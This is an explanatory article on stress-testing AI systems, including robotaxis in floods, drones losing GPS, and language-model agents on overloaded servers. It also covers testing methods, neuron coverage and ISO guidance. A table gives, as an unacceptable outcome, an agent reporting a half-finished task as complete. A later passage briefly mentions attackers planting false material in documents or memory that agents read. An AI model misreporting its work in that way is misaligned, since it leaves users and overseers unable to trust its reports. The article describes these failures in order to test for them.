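# Safety testing of AI systems under high load, unexpected inputs and degraded conditions

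## What keeping working under stress means

Stress testing checks whether an AI system stays safe when conditions are worse than its designers planned for. The stress can be bad weather, a failed sensor or software tool, an input nobody foresaw, or more demand than the system can handle. Robotaxis, drones and software agents built on language models all encounter such conditions in ordinary use.

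On 20 April 2026, an empty robotaxi operated by the US company Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. Its software detected water that might be impassable, and the car slowed down but drove on. Waymo described the event in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (NHTSA, 2026), a defect notice to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Another Waymo made the opposite mistake during a storm in San Francisco on 18 November 2026. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that it stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few lanes that traffic could still use.

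Drones depend heavily on GPS, a satellite system, to determine their position. On 5 July 2021, an 8.4 kg fixed-wing Cobra drone was flying beyond its operator's sight over Spadeadam in northern England. Its flight control system relied on GPS and had a second control mode for when GPS failed. When GPS failed, the system did not detect the loss. The drone went out of control at 490 feet (about 150 metres) and hit the ground, according to the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2022).

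An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps by calling software tools. The model usually runs on servers that many customers share, and those servers can become overloaded. *Claude API errors*, a reference page from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists 529 as the code for a temporary overload. When Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, receives this code, it retries up to ten times, with growing pauses, before showing the user an error. On 29 September 2026, a wider outage stopped many users from starting agent sessions, and some messages sent within that hour may have been lost, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026). Anthropic gave no cause in that report, so overload may not explain the outage. Whatever the cause, an agent interrupted halfway through a task can leave some files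 changed and others not.

### The basic terms

A *learned component* is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. The software that finds cars, people and lanes in a robotaxi's camera images is usually a learned component, and so is a language model. Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems*, note that such a component is harder to predict in situations it has not met before. In any real product, it is surrounded by conventional software, which can also fail under stress. The Cobra changed control modes when GPS quality crossed a fixed threshold, which is an ordinary written rule.

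The *operational design domain*, or ODD, is the stated set of conditions in which a system is meant to work safely. The term comes from SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for automated driving. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, gives limits on weather, place, time of day, traffic and road type as examples. Developers write an ODD down before testing starts, and they can change it quickly without changing the machine. On the day of the April flood, Waymo narrowed its cars' ODD by using weather-related controls and new maps to keep them away from fast roads that were likely to flood, which did not improve the cars' ability to cope with water.

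*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) uses the broader idea of an operational envelope for AI systems in general. The envelope covers a system's intended users, the kinds of input it will receive and the tools it will have, as well as the weather and roads that matter to a car.

A *degraded condition* is a state in which a sensor, a link, a tool or the surroundings are worse than normal while the system is still running. *Load* is the amount of work that a system, its computers or its human helpers have to do at one time. The two often occur together. For example, a storm can degrade the view of the road for a whole fleet of robotaxis, and many of them may request help in the same hour.

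A *fault* is a cause, inside or outside the system, and a *failure* is the wrong behaviour that results. For the Cobra, the fault was the loss of GPS and the failure was uncontrolled flight. A working second mode is supposed to prevent a fault from leading to a failure. *Fault injection* means deliberately causing a fault to see how the system responds.

A system can fail even when no part is broken. Scholz and colleagues explain that ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in road vehicles, such as a dead circuit or a software bug, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but something in the surroundings exposes a limit in the design. The April flood incident seems to fall under ISO 21448. Waymo reported no broken part, but said that on faster roads its cars might slow for a flooded lane without stopping.

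*Robustness* is how little performance falls when conditions or inputs change. *Graceful degradation* means losing performance step by step and in a known way, without sudden or hidden failure. A system can have one without much of the other. For example, a perception system might work perfectly in drizzle, steady rain and downpour, then suddenly stop detecting anything when the rain gets heavier. It is robust up to that point but does not degrade gracefully.

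A *fallback* is what a system does when it can no longer do its task normally, such as slowing, stopping, refusing or asking a person. The standard definition for automated driving is narrower. Standardland's entry on *fallback* says that a person takes over the driving or the system brings the car to a *minimal risk condition* when the car leaves its operational design domain (ODD) or a failure affects driving. The usual example of a minimal risk condition is a car stopped at the roadside.

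### Four acceptable results

A system under stress can respond acceptably in four ways: it can keep full performance, continue with reduced performance within limits its developers know, stop safely, or refuse the task or hand it over to a person. Testing most needs to exclude wrong actions taken without warning. These outcomes might look as follows for the three kinds of system.

| Result | Robotaxi in heavy rain | Drone without GPS | Agent on overloaded servers |
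|---|---|---|---|
| Full performance | Drives its normal route with safe gaps | Holds its course using other sensors | Retries and finishes, a little late |
| Reduced performance within known limits | Drives slower and leaves a longer gap | Flies a shorter, simpler route | Uses a backup model that someone has checked on the same task |
| Safe stop | Parks clear of traffic | Lands inside a cleared area | Saves its work and halts where it can restart |
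| Refusal or handover | Stays in the depot, or asks a remote operator | Stays on the ground, or gives control to a pilot who is ready | Declines, or tells the user what remains to do |
| Wrong action with no warning (unacceptable) | Drives into deep water | Flies on with a false position | Reports a half-finished task as complete |

Reduced performance is acceptable only if somebody has worked out the limits beforehand. Fraunhofer's *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs* gives an example from motorway driving. A car follows another at a distance that is safe on a dry road. When rain starts, the tyres grip less and the same distance may no longer be safe. The following car can try to drop back, but that takes time. The paper therefore sets two thresholds, one for the braking power the car must still have if the vehicle in front brakes hard, and one for how long it may take to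 reach a safe distance again. These thresholds determine whether the car may keep driving or must make a minimum-risk manoeuvre. The Waymo that slowed for flood water in April also reduced its performance, but it could not cross the water even at a lower speed.

Agents have a comparable option. Claude Code can try up to three backup models in order when its main model is overloaded, according to JessYT's *Claude Code Now Falls Back to a Backup Model*, which cites Anthropic's documentation. This counts as reduced performance within known limits only if someone has tried the backup on the same work.

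Refusal can apply to a whole fleet. *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (St. Clair, 2026) reported that Waymo agreed to pause its San Francisco service from 23 November 2026, before a forecast storm and very high tides arrived. Handover is harder because a person must notice it and be able to act. In December 2019 a survey drone near Newcastle suffered a GPS-compass error and switched to a mode that required manual flying, but in practice nobody took control. By the time the pilot and the observer realised that the return-to-home function was not working, the wind had carried the drone behind a line of trees, and it hit the roof of a house. AAIB (2020) found that both had relied mainly on automated flight and had not practised for emergencies since finishing their training in 2018.

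A wrong action with no warning is worse than any of these because it prevents the remedies from being used. Under University of York guidance on autonomous vehicles, developers should demonstrate that a vehicle operates safely within its stated conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. The Cobra had a safe state ready but could not detect when it was needed, so the second control mode was never used.

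The same thing can happen less noticeably in software. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current, a technician follows it, and no single part appears to have failed. Overload can have a similar effect. Anthropic warns that an error can occur partway through a response, after the server has sent a success code. A program that checks only that code may pass on a partial answer as if it were complete.

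### Reliability and safety

Reliability is about whether a system does its job, and safety is about whether it causes harm. A robotaxi that pulls over in a cloudburst and stays there has failed to complete its trip, but its passenger is probably safe. A robotaxi that drives through every flood is dangerous, even if it gets across 99 times in 100.

Pan and colleagues define reliability more generously, counting a system as reliable if it detects that its reasoning is incomplete and then abstains or passes the matter to a person. This makes sense for a medical or legal assistant, where the main danger is a made-up answer stated confidently. But if every abstention counts as a success, a system that always abstains gets a perfect score without finishing any tasks, so it is better to count finished tasks and harmful outcomes separately.

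Stopping is not always safe. A minimal risk condition is meant to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not be completed, according to the SAE definition repeated in Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019). A car stopped in the path of a fire engine can meet that definition. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion* (2026), a machine-written incident summary, describes a Waymo that held up emergency crews for more than three minutes at a fatal gas explosion while a remote dispatcher asked for an officer's identification. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a disabled Waymo stopped an ambulance on its way to a call during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, and that the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.

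*Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, from the US regulator NHTSA, reports a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police, fire and ambulance crews. In its letter to developers, the agency calls the inability to detect and respond to emergency scenes a functional insufficiency and rejects the idea that these scenes are rare edge cases. Whether a stop is safe therefore depends on where the car stands, who else needs the road, and how fast somebody can move it. Stopping can also be unsafe for an AI agent, for example if it halts after deleting the old copy of a file and before writing the new one.

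### Accidents and attacks

Unlike rain or a worn motor, an attacker looks for weak points and tries something else when engineers fix one. A developer can estimate from weather records how often a city floods, but last year's attacks are a poor guide to next year's. Pan and colleagues include adversarial conditions in the envelope that a developer should specify, and they cite work on attackers who plant false material in the documents or stored memory that an agent later reads. Finding such attacks is mainly a job for security testing, while stress testing deals mainly with accidental failures.

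GPS jamming can be either an attack or an incidental hazard. A jammer is a radio transmitter that drowns out the weak signals from satellites. Someone who uses one to bring down a particular drone is plainly attacking it, but the interference also reaches other receivers nearby. Urban Air Mobility News reports that a transmitter could affect drones with general-purpose GPS receivers up to 1,040 metres away. For a survey drone that happens to be within that range, the effect may be much the same as that of a tall building or a poor antenna. In either case, the drone has to detect the loss of signal and navigate by other means. Spoofing, in which a transmitter imitates the satellites and feeds the receiver a false position, is much closer to a pure attack, since the receiver may not detect anything wrong.

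Server overload can also be accidental or deliberate. An agent can end up waiting for an answer because many ordinary customers send requests at once or because someone floods the server on purpose.

### Where stress enters the system

A robotaxi can be pictured as a chain with five links:

sensors → learned perception → planning → control → human support

A self-driving car's sensors measure its surroundings. Learned perception turns the measurements into a description, such as a cyclist ahead on the right. Planning chooses what to do, and control works the brakes and steering. Human support means people who help when the car cannot resolve a situation by itself.

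In a self-driving car, rain, fog and the loss of GPS mostly affect the sensors. Unexpected inputs affect perception, because even a sharp picture from a clean camera may show something unlike anything in the training data. Changed conditions can also affect planning and control. When it starts to rain, a following distance that was safe may become too short, and the brakes become less effective on the wet road. High load causes delays wherever work queues up. On the car's own computer, it delays perception and planning, and a correct decision to brake is of little use if it comes a second too late.

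A fault in one part of a system can cause failures in the parts that depend on it. In March 2025, a drone in a 540-drone light show over Durham suffered vibrations, possibly from a worn motor, that corrupted its estimates of position and height. The estimates wrongly indicated that the drone was descending, so its control system applied thrust and it climbed to 196 metres. An automatic fallback then cut the motors, and the drone fell into a hedge 50 metres outside the area the operator had kept clear (AAIB, 2025).

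An agent has a similar chain, although Pan and colleagues draw it as a loop of sensing, thinking and acting. Tool replies take the place of sensors, the language model handles perception and planning, further tool calls provide control, and the user or a supervisor provides human support. A broken tool can therefore return a false reading or fail to carry out an action, while overloaded servers disrupt the perception and planning in between. Pan and colleagues list retrying without limit and asking for help too late among the failures of the loop. Endless retries also add to the load that caused the trouble.

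Human support is easy to forget because it has little to do on a quiet day. Robotaxi companies employ remote assistance operators to guide cars through difficult or uncertain situations, according to a US Senate letter (Markey, 2026). In the November storm, one Waymo rider spent an hour and a half in a car that pulled over more than ten times, and could no longer get through to customer support. The rider guessed that too many people were calling at once. The safety researcher Philip Koopman similarly described the blackout jams as an operational management failure, with too many cars needing help at the same time (Fortune, 2025). A company that sizes its support team for an average day will have too few people in a storm, when many cars need help at once.

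## How testing a learned system differs from testing conventional software

A delivery robot might have a hand-written speed limiter that caps it at 20 km/h and a learned component that finds pedestrians in camera images. A tester would check the two quite differently.

| | Speed limiter | Pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Never command more than 20 km/h | Find the people in the picture |
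| Test inputs | Requests for 19, 20 and 21 km/h, a negative number and a missing value | 5,000 photographs of streets |
| Expected results | 19, 20 and 20 km/h, then two error messages | Boxes that people have drawn around each pedestrian |
| Outcome | Pass or fail on each input | A miss rate, such as 2% |

The tester uses boundary-value testing, picking 19, 20 and 21 because programmers often make mistakes at the edge of a rule, for example by writing "less than" where they meant "less than or equal to". The limiter makes a single comparison, so a request for 5 km/h follows the same path through the code as a request for 19, and a request for 35 follows the same path as 21. A few inputs therefore give good evidence about all the others, whereas no set of 5,000 photographs can give equally good evidence about every street.

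### Missing rules and uncertain results

The limiter's requirement specifies the correct response to every possible request. Nobody can write such a requirement for detecting pedestrians, because it would have to cover a child half hidden by a van, a person in a wheelchair and a reflection in a shop window. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) draws the same contrast for automatic braking. The designers of hand-written braking software decide in advance how the car will respond to its radar and speed readings, and reviewers can check the code against those decisions. A learned system determines its response during use, after testing has ended. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) describes the training data as the de facto requirements, so a tester has to ask whether the data are complete. If they contain almost no one on crutches,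 there may be no document that records the gap.

A learned system can also give very different outputs for similar inputs. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) describes a steering network that correctly turned left when shown a picture of a bend, but turned right, into the guardrail, when shown a slightly darker version. This is consistent with Lohn's finding that average performance falls only gradually as inputs move away from the training data, because an average over thousands of images can fall slowly while the answers on individual images change sharply. A detector may find a pedestrian in clear weather and in heavy rain but miss the same person in drizzle.

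The detector's result is a rate with some uncertainty. If it misses 100 pedestrians in 5,000 images, the measured miss rate is 2%, and the true rate for streets like those in the photographs is probably between about 1.6% and 2.4%. The rarer the failures have to be, the more images a team needs. Lohn calculated that a system processing ten images a second would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to fail no more than once in a thousand hours, the least demanding of the aviation levels he lists. A robot can tolerate more errors than that if it sees the same person again a moment later, but whatever hid the person in one image may well hide them in the next.

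Some systems give different outputs for the same input. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, and their outputs can also vary with the load on the server. Koopman and Wagner describe a route planner that generates random candidate paths and picks the best. A tester who fixes the random numbers may be able to repeat a test of the planner alone. In a complete vehicle, small differences in starting conditions can change what follows, so exact repetition may be practically impossible. Because one pass is weak evidence, testers run the same task many times. A measure for agents called pass^k counts a task as passed only if all k runs succeed.

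Finally, many failures look like normal operation. A limiter that receives a missing value may crash, which is easy to notice, but the steering network returned an ordinary steering command for the darker picture. A detector that misses a pedestrian may report an empty road with high confidence, so the planning software receives no signal to slow down. Testers therefore need to record the system's confidence along with its answers. Pan and colleagues recommend checking both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is whether stated confidence matches observed performance. For example, about 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence should be right. Discrimination is whether the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. A system can do well on one and badly on the other, and a fallback triggered by low confidence needs both.

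### The oracle problem

A *test oracle* is a source of information for deciding whether a test has passed. The written requirement serves as the oracle for the speed limiter. The pedestrian detector's only oracle is the set of boxes that people drew, and people must draw more for each new photograph. The *oracle problem* is the difficulty of deciding whether a test has passed when no oracle is readily available. *Guidelines on the testing of AI-based systems*, a technical report from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2020), calls this problem the main challenge in testing AI-based systems.

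Even experts can struggle to determine the correct output for a test input. Pei and colleagues give the example of a network that detects malicious programs. A security professional often cannot tell whether a program is malicious without running it, and running each one in an isolated environment is slow. Stress conditions make labelling harder still. Fog that hides a pedestrian from the camera also hides them from the person labelling the image, who may need a second sensor or a clear picture of the same scene. An agent's task may have many acceptable answers. For example, two agents can correctly tidy the same shared folder in different ways.

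One remedy is a *pseudo-oracle*, a separately built version of the system that receives the same inputs. ISO calls the comparison back-to-back testing. If one driving system turns left where several others turn right, at least one of them is probably wrong, and a person needs to review only the cases where they disagree. But systems with similar training data can make the same mistake, which the comparison won't detect. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so a second copy of a model makes a poor pseudo-oracle for the first.

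Another remedy is to check something weaker than the full answer. *Metamorphic testing* checks how the output changes when the tester alters the input in a known way. For agents, Pan and colleagues advise recording whether the agent finished and also whether it respected its permissions, used valid information and avoided unacceptable side effects. The tester of the folder-tidying agent need not know the ideal arrangement to check that every file still exists.

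### Code coverage and neuron coverage

*Code coverage* is the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests have run. It is useful for the speed limiter because it shows a tester who has only tried 19 km/h that the line imposing the cap has never run.

Code coverage measures how much of a program's code runs during testing. It is of little use for neural networks, the learned components in most image detectors and language models. A network consists of layers of simple computing units called neurons. Each neuron combines the numbers it receives, using weights set in training, and passes a result to the next layer. The program that does this arithmetic is short, and nearly all of it runs for every input. In most of the systems that Pei and colleagues tested, one randomly chosen input ran all of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons.

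They proposed counting neurons in place of lines:

neuron coverage = neurons that at least one test input raises above a threshold ÷ all neurons

Neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a test activates, depends heavily on the threshold for counting a neuron as active. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six neurons. For the same network and input, coverage falls from 67% (four active neurons) to 17% (one active neuron) when the threshold is raised from 0 to 0.75.

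Pei and colleagues built DeepXplore, a tool that uses neuron coverage to generate tests. It takes an unlabelled image and several networks trained for the same task, then alters the image step by step to make one network's output differ from the others' and to activate neurons that earlier tests left inactive. The researchers tried it on 15 networks with 132,057 neurons in total. It found thousands of wrong behaviours, on average about one per second on a laptop, and reached 34.4% higher neuron coverage than the same number of random inputs.

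The tool succeeded at finding failures, but it was also searching for disagreements, so it was unclear how much neuron coverage had contributed. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that the failures found by high-coverage testing more likely came from the deliberate search for errors than from the coverage. High coverage is also easy to reach. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly all of a network's neurons, and reports that more failures were found after coverage had reached 100%.

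Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the idea on a larger scale. They modified two standard attack methods with a term that pushed the altered images towards higher coverage, and generated 2,095 test sets with more than 200,000 images for eight networks. Only 2 of their 64 results showed a strong positive link between coverage and the number of failures found, while 33 showed a negative link. In 44 of the 64, images were less natural when coverage was higher. The researchers stress that these are correlations. They warn against making coverage the goal when generating tests, but do not call the measure useless.

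Their failures came from deliberately altered images, whereas a robot mostly sees ordinary ones. The evidence for coverage is no better on ordinary images. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) cites several studies that found no significant correlation between coverage and the number of misclassified inputs in natural test sets.

Researchers have since proposed more elaborate measures, such as NLC (2023), which is based on how widely the outputs of the neurons in each layer vary and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, point out that the NLC score can fall when a tester adds tests. For example, if two inputs produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two inputs that produce +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. NLC's designers tried to prevent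 this by ignoring any input that would lower the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. Kim and colleagues measured differences of up to 10.42% from order alone. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester cannot use it to decide when to stop.

*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that coverage measures were also of limited use for finding errors in language models. It tested several measures on older models, including BERT, GPT-2 and T5. Inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with harmless noise, so most of the increase came from the inputs being new. Using coverage to guide test generation produced a few per cent more inputs that caused errors. The measures were better at tracking how diverse the inputs were, which they did in 26 of 33 configurations.

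Neuron coverage may therefore help a tester notice that a test set lacks variety, but a high score is not a reason to release a system. For stress testing, counting the test cases for each condition is more useful, such as the number of pedestrian images for each combination of rain and darkness.

### Why a fix can break something else

Suppose the team retrains the pedestrian detector and runs both versions on the same 5,000 images, each showing one pedestrian. The old version misses 100 pedestrians and the new one misses 90, so the miss rate falls from 2.0% to 1.8%. But the new version's 90 misses include 40 pedestrians that the old version detected.

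| | New version finds the pedestrian | New version misses the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version finds the pedestrian** | 4,860 | 40 |
| **Old version misses the pedestrian** | 50 | 50 |

After retraining, the model got 50 images right that it had previously got wrong, but it also made 40 new errors. Even the overall improvement is doubtful. If the two versions were equally good, each of these 90 images would be equally likely to favour either version, and a split at least as uneven as 50 to 40 would occur about one time in three.

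The new misses may also be more dangerous than the old ones. Suppose 200 of the images show rain, and the old version missed 10 of those while the new one misses 30. The miss rate in rain has tripled, from 5% to 15%, even though the overall miss rate has improved. A team that looks only at the overall rate would release a detector that is worse in the conditions where pedestrians are already hardest to see.

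Fixing the speed limiter carries less risk of this kind. If the cap is wrong, an engineer can correct the line that sets it and search for other code that uses the same value. A neural network has no separate line of code for rain or wheelchairs. The same weights affect its answers on many images, and retraining adjusts them to reduce the total error on the training data. An adjustment that improves its answers on many images can make it miss objects it previously found in a few others.

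Published results often don't show what a system lost in exchange for an improvement. Pei and colleagues improved accuracy by up to 3% by retraining networks on inputs that DeepXplore generated, but a gain in accuracy doesn't show how many previously correct answers a network now gets wrong. Pan and colleagues describe a laboratory study in which an image classifier's accuracy could fall and then recover as researchers retrained it against attacks. They also warn that a system that updates itself may lose abilities. Changing an agent's model or rewording its instructions carries a similar risk.

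Teams should therefore keep each version's result on each image and review new misses before release. They can also keep a smaller set of images on which any new miss blocks the release. The set needs fresh images from time to time, because a team that repeatedly adjusts a detector to pass the same test will eventually fit it to that test.

### Large conventional systems have some of the same problems

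Conventional software has some of these problems too. Large systems have incomplete specifications, and testers have long dealt with flaky tests, which pass on one run and fail on the next without any change to the code. The Cobra drone's hand-written rule for changing control modes failed in a condition its designers had not handled. Harel-Canada and colleagues note that even code coverage may not be correlated with finding defects. Lohn quotes DO-178C, the aviation software standard, which says that nobody can quantify the likelihood of a software error as they can for random hardware failures.

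The objection is largely right. Learned and conventional systems differ in degree, not in kind, on specification, repeatability and coverage. Learned components are even easier to test in some ways. A tester can run a detector on thousands of labelled images overnight and estimate its failure rate, which is seldom possible for a whole payment system. A detector with fixed weights also normally gives the same output for the same image on the same computer.

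Learned systems are harder to repair than conventional software. Once engineers can reproduce a failure in conventional software, they can usually find the lines responsible and work out which other parts depend on them. With a neural network, they can reproduce the failure exactly and still have no readable rule to correct. They can retrain the network, restrict where it operates or put conventional software around it, and then they have to test again.

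### What carries over

Much of a robotaxi or an agent is ordinary software, and ordinary tests work on it. Koopman and Wagner describe robustness tests that feed valid and invalid values, such as a missing number or corrupted laser measurements, into the connections between a vehicle's software parts. The tests exposed programs that accepted outdated readings, failed when the clock jumped backwards, or ran out of memory on large arrays. Some of these defects had gone undetected in extensive field testing.

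Koopman and Wagner also recommend putting the safety requirements in a separate hand-written monitor that shuts the vehicle down if the learned software does something unsafe. Testers can check the boundary values of a speed limiter, for example, even if they cannot write a full specification for the software that requests the speed. The monitor only helps with dangers that somebody can express as a rule, and it cannot find a pedestrian whom the detector has missed.

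Pan and colleagues review the established methods of reliability engineering and ask what has to change for AI systems. The table below gives the main part of their mapping.

| Established method | Use for AI systems | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Failure analysis: listing how each part can fail, why, and with what effect | Covers models, data, tools and human supervision | Includes failures in an agent's memory and conduct, and where parts connect |
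| Failure reporting and correction | Logs each incident with its cause and the action taken | Incident reports need a record of use, such as miles or tool calls |
| Accelerated testing: applying more stress than normal use does | Uses more task cycles, corrupted inputs, bad weather or tool faults | Stress can mean a reworded question or misleading content |
| Reliability growth: tracking failures as engineers make repairs | Compares failure rates before and after each change | A repair can be retraining, a new policy or tighter limits on actions |
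| Reliability case: a written argument with evidence | States the operating limits, measures and test results | Evidence expires when the model, its documents or its tools change |

A conventional software team records which version of the code passed which tests, but an AI team also has to record the weights, the training data, the instructions given to the model and the versions of its tools. Pan and colleagues say that a team should document any change to these and retest the affected parts. After retraining, it is hard to know which parts are affected, so running the full test set again is safer.

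Pan and colleagues illustrate reliability growth with 479 disengagements, or exits from autonomous mode, that four companies reported in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo had the most events, 224, but the lowest rate, 0.083 per thousand miles, because its cars drove much further. Cruise's rate fell by about 7% a month and Pony AI's by about 14%. Waymo's fell by about 2% a month, but after allowing for clustering among the events, the researchers could not distinguish that from no change. A disengagement is not a crash, and the data omit dangerous moments when nobody took over. The calculation would work equally well for an agent's unsafe tool calls if companies recorded the agent's total number of calls.

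### ISO/IEC guidance on testing AI

The ISO (2020) technical report is still available for free. It covers back-to-back and metamorphic testing, and defines neuron coverage and several related measures. The material on neuron coverage warrants caution because the report came out in November 2020, the same month that Harel-Canada and colleagues presented their evidence against the measure.

The current overview is ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, which ISO (2025) published with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) in November 2025. It largely supports the view that conventional methods also apply to AI systems. It explains how to test these systems using ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, the general series of standards for software testing. According to its introduction, the series' basic concepts can apply to any AI system, and the usual test documents can be used too. A team first identifies the risks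 in the system and its development, then chooses tests based on them. The specification adds special types of test for data quality and AI models, as well as special coverage measures.

In *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026), the certification company SGS described this document as the first milestone of a larger series. Part 3, on verification and validation, was still a draft in February 2026 (ISO, 2026). Part 7 covers red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. ISO lists Part 8, on systems that produce text from written prompts, as an approved project with a working draft.

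A BSI project page describes the guidance on testing and verification as high-level and not specific to any type of AI system. A team testing a drone or a software agent still has to work out its own stress conditions and pass criteria.

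## Setting the operating limits and writing the tests first

Testers can judge how well a robotaxi copes with rain only if someone has decided how much rain it must handle and what counts as handling it. In test-driven safety engineering, a team makes both decisions before it builds or changes the system. The team lists the hazards, writes tests for them, runs the tests on the current system to see which fail, and then changes the system until they all pass. The example below is a robotaxi that drives at up to 50 km/h and has to detect pedestrians at a crossing in the rain.

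### Where the idea comes from

In test-driven development, a programmer writes a test before writing the code that it checks. *Algorithm-driven Development* (2026) describes a cycle of three phases called red, green and refactor. In the red phase, the programmer writes a test for something the program cannot do yet, so the test fails. In the green phase, they write just enough code to pass it. In the refactor phase, they tidy the code and rerun the tests to check that everything still works. For the delivery robot's speed limiter, the first test might check that a request for 21 km/h returns 20 km/h.

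"Test-driven safety engineering" is a loose name for several overlapping practices, and no standard defines it as a method. Safety engineers have long derived requirements from hazards and tests from those requirements. Writing the tests first and checking that they fail comes from software development, and there is little evidence about how much it improves safety.

*Keeping Continuous Deliveries Safe* (2016) proposes updating the hazard analysis whenever the code changes and automatically generating tests from that analysis. *A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach* (2016) describes an algorithm that generates test cases for each safety requirement from a model of safe behaviour.

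Wang and Wagner (2018), in *Combining STPA and BDD for Safety Analysis and Verification in Agile Development*, ran an experiment on a similar combination. They used a hazard analysis called STPA to find unsafe control actions, then turned each one into a test with the form "given, when, then". For example, one unsafe control action is a self-parking car failing to stop for an obstacle. The test is that, given the car is parking itself, when its ultrasonic sensor reports an obstacle closer than a set distance, then the car must stop immediately.

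The researchers asked 44 students to test the software of two small Lego vehicles, using either this method or ordinary acceptance testing. On a scale from −2 to +2, the students using the new method rated communication at about 1.2, compared with about 0 for the others. The two groups did not differ significantly in how quickly they worked, how much code their tests covered or how well their tests found faults. The students wrote their tests after the code, so the experiment could not show whether writing tests first helps.

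Requirements for learned components are also hard to write, as the pedestrian detector showed. Shahbeigi and Hawkins's *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* warns that traditional methods may not suit these components. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) calls for a new engineering discipline that combines machine learning with systems engineering.

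The best argument for writing tests first is that it's harder to bend a criterion to fit a result that nobody has seen yet.

### From hazards to measurable limits

The team starts by listing hazards. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues) describes the main one here, in which the car fails to stop for a pedestrian because the learned component did not detect them. Rain can cause this failure because drops on the lens blur the picture, umbrellas change people's outlines, and a wet road reflects headlights. ISO 21448 (2022) calls such circumstances *triggering conditions* because they set off a weakness already in the design.

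The team then turns each condition into a variable with a unit. "Heavy rain" is a poor limit because two testers may disagree about whether the same afternoon qualifies. Millimetres per hour is better, but the team also has to choose an averaging period. If 6 mm falls in ten minutes and the rest of the hour is dry, the average for the hour is 6 mm/h, but a car on the road during those ten minutes drove through rain falling at 36 mm/h.

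| Condition | Vague limit | Measurable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | No heavy rain | Up to 10 mm/h, averaged over one minute |
| Camera | Clean lens | Drops and dirt cover no more than 2% of the image |
| Road surface | Not too slippery | The car can brake at 4 m/s² or more |
| Speed | Moderate | Up to 50 km/h |

These figures are illustrative, and the 10 mm/h limit would be provisional until tests in rain showed where detection starts to fail.

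A checklist can help a team avoid overlooking a condition. *A Framework for Automated Driving System Testable Cases and Scenarios* (Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka, 2018), written for the US Department of Transportation, includes one with six categories: physical infrastructure, operational constraints such as speed and traffic, objects, connectivity, environmental conditions, and zones such as school areas. Its sample operational design domain (ODD) for a system that drives in traffic jams allows divided highways with clear lane markings, excludes intersections, and requires heavy traffic and a speed limit below 37 mph (60 km/h). Rain was harder to define. The report divides it into light, moderate and heavy, and recommends further work to quantify such categories.

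Sometimes a team can calculate a limit. *A Systematic Methodology for Specifying the Operational Design Domain of Automated Vehicles*, by Eichenseer, Sarkar and Shakeri, starts from a UN regulation on automated lane keeping, which requires a car travelling at 130 km/h to be able to detect objects at least 150 metres ahead. In the paper's simulation, a camera had a range of 204.8 metres by day but only 135.0 metres at night. The ODD of a car with only that camera therefore has to exclude driving at 130 km/h at night. Adding lidar, which measures distance with laser light, raised the night range to 193.4 metres, so the exclusion was no longer needed. The required range also depends on speed, so driving more slowly at night might be another option.

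### Required behaviour and pass criteria

*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) gives a requirement that suits the example. When the car is 50 metres away, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing, in their correct positions, under all the listed conditions.

The team should check that 50 metres is enough. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 14 metres per second. Braking at 4 m/s² on a wet road, it needs 24 metres to stop. If the car takes one second to confirm the detection and apply the brakes, that adds 14 metres, for a total of 38. Detecting the pedestrian at 50 metres therefore leaves 12 metres to spare.

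The pass criterion turns this requirement into a count. For example, the detector might have to find at least 990 of 1,000 pedestrians by the 50-metre point in every band of rain, and cause no more than one unnecessary stop per 1,000 empty crossings. Without the second limit, a detector could pass by reporting a pedestrian in every picture.

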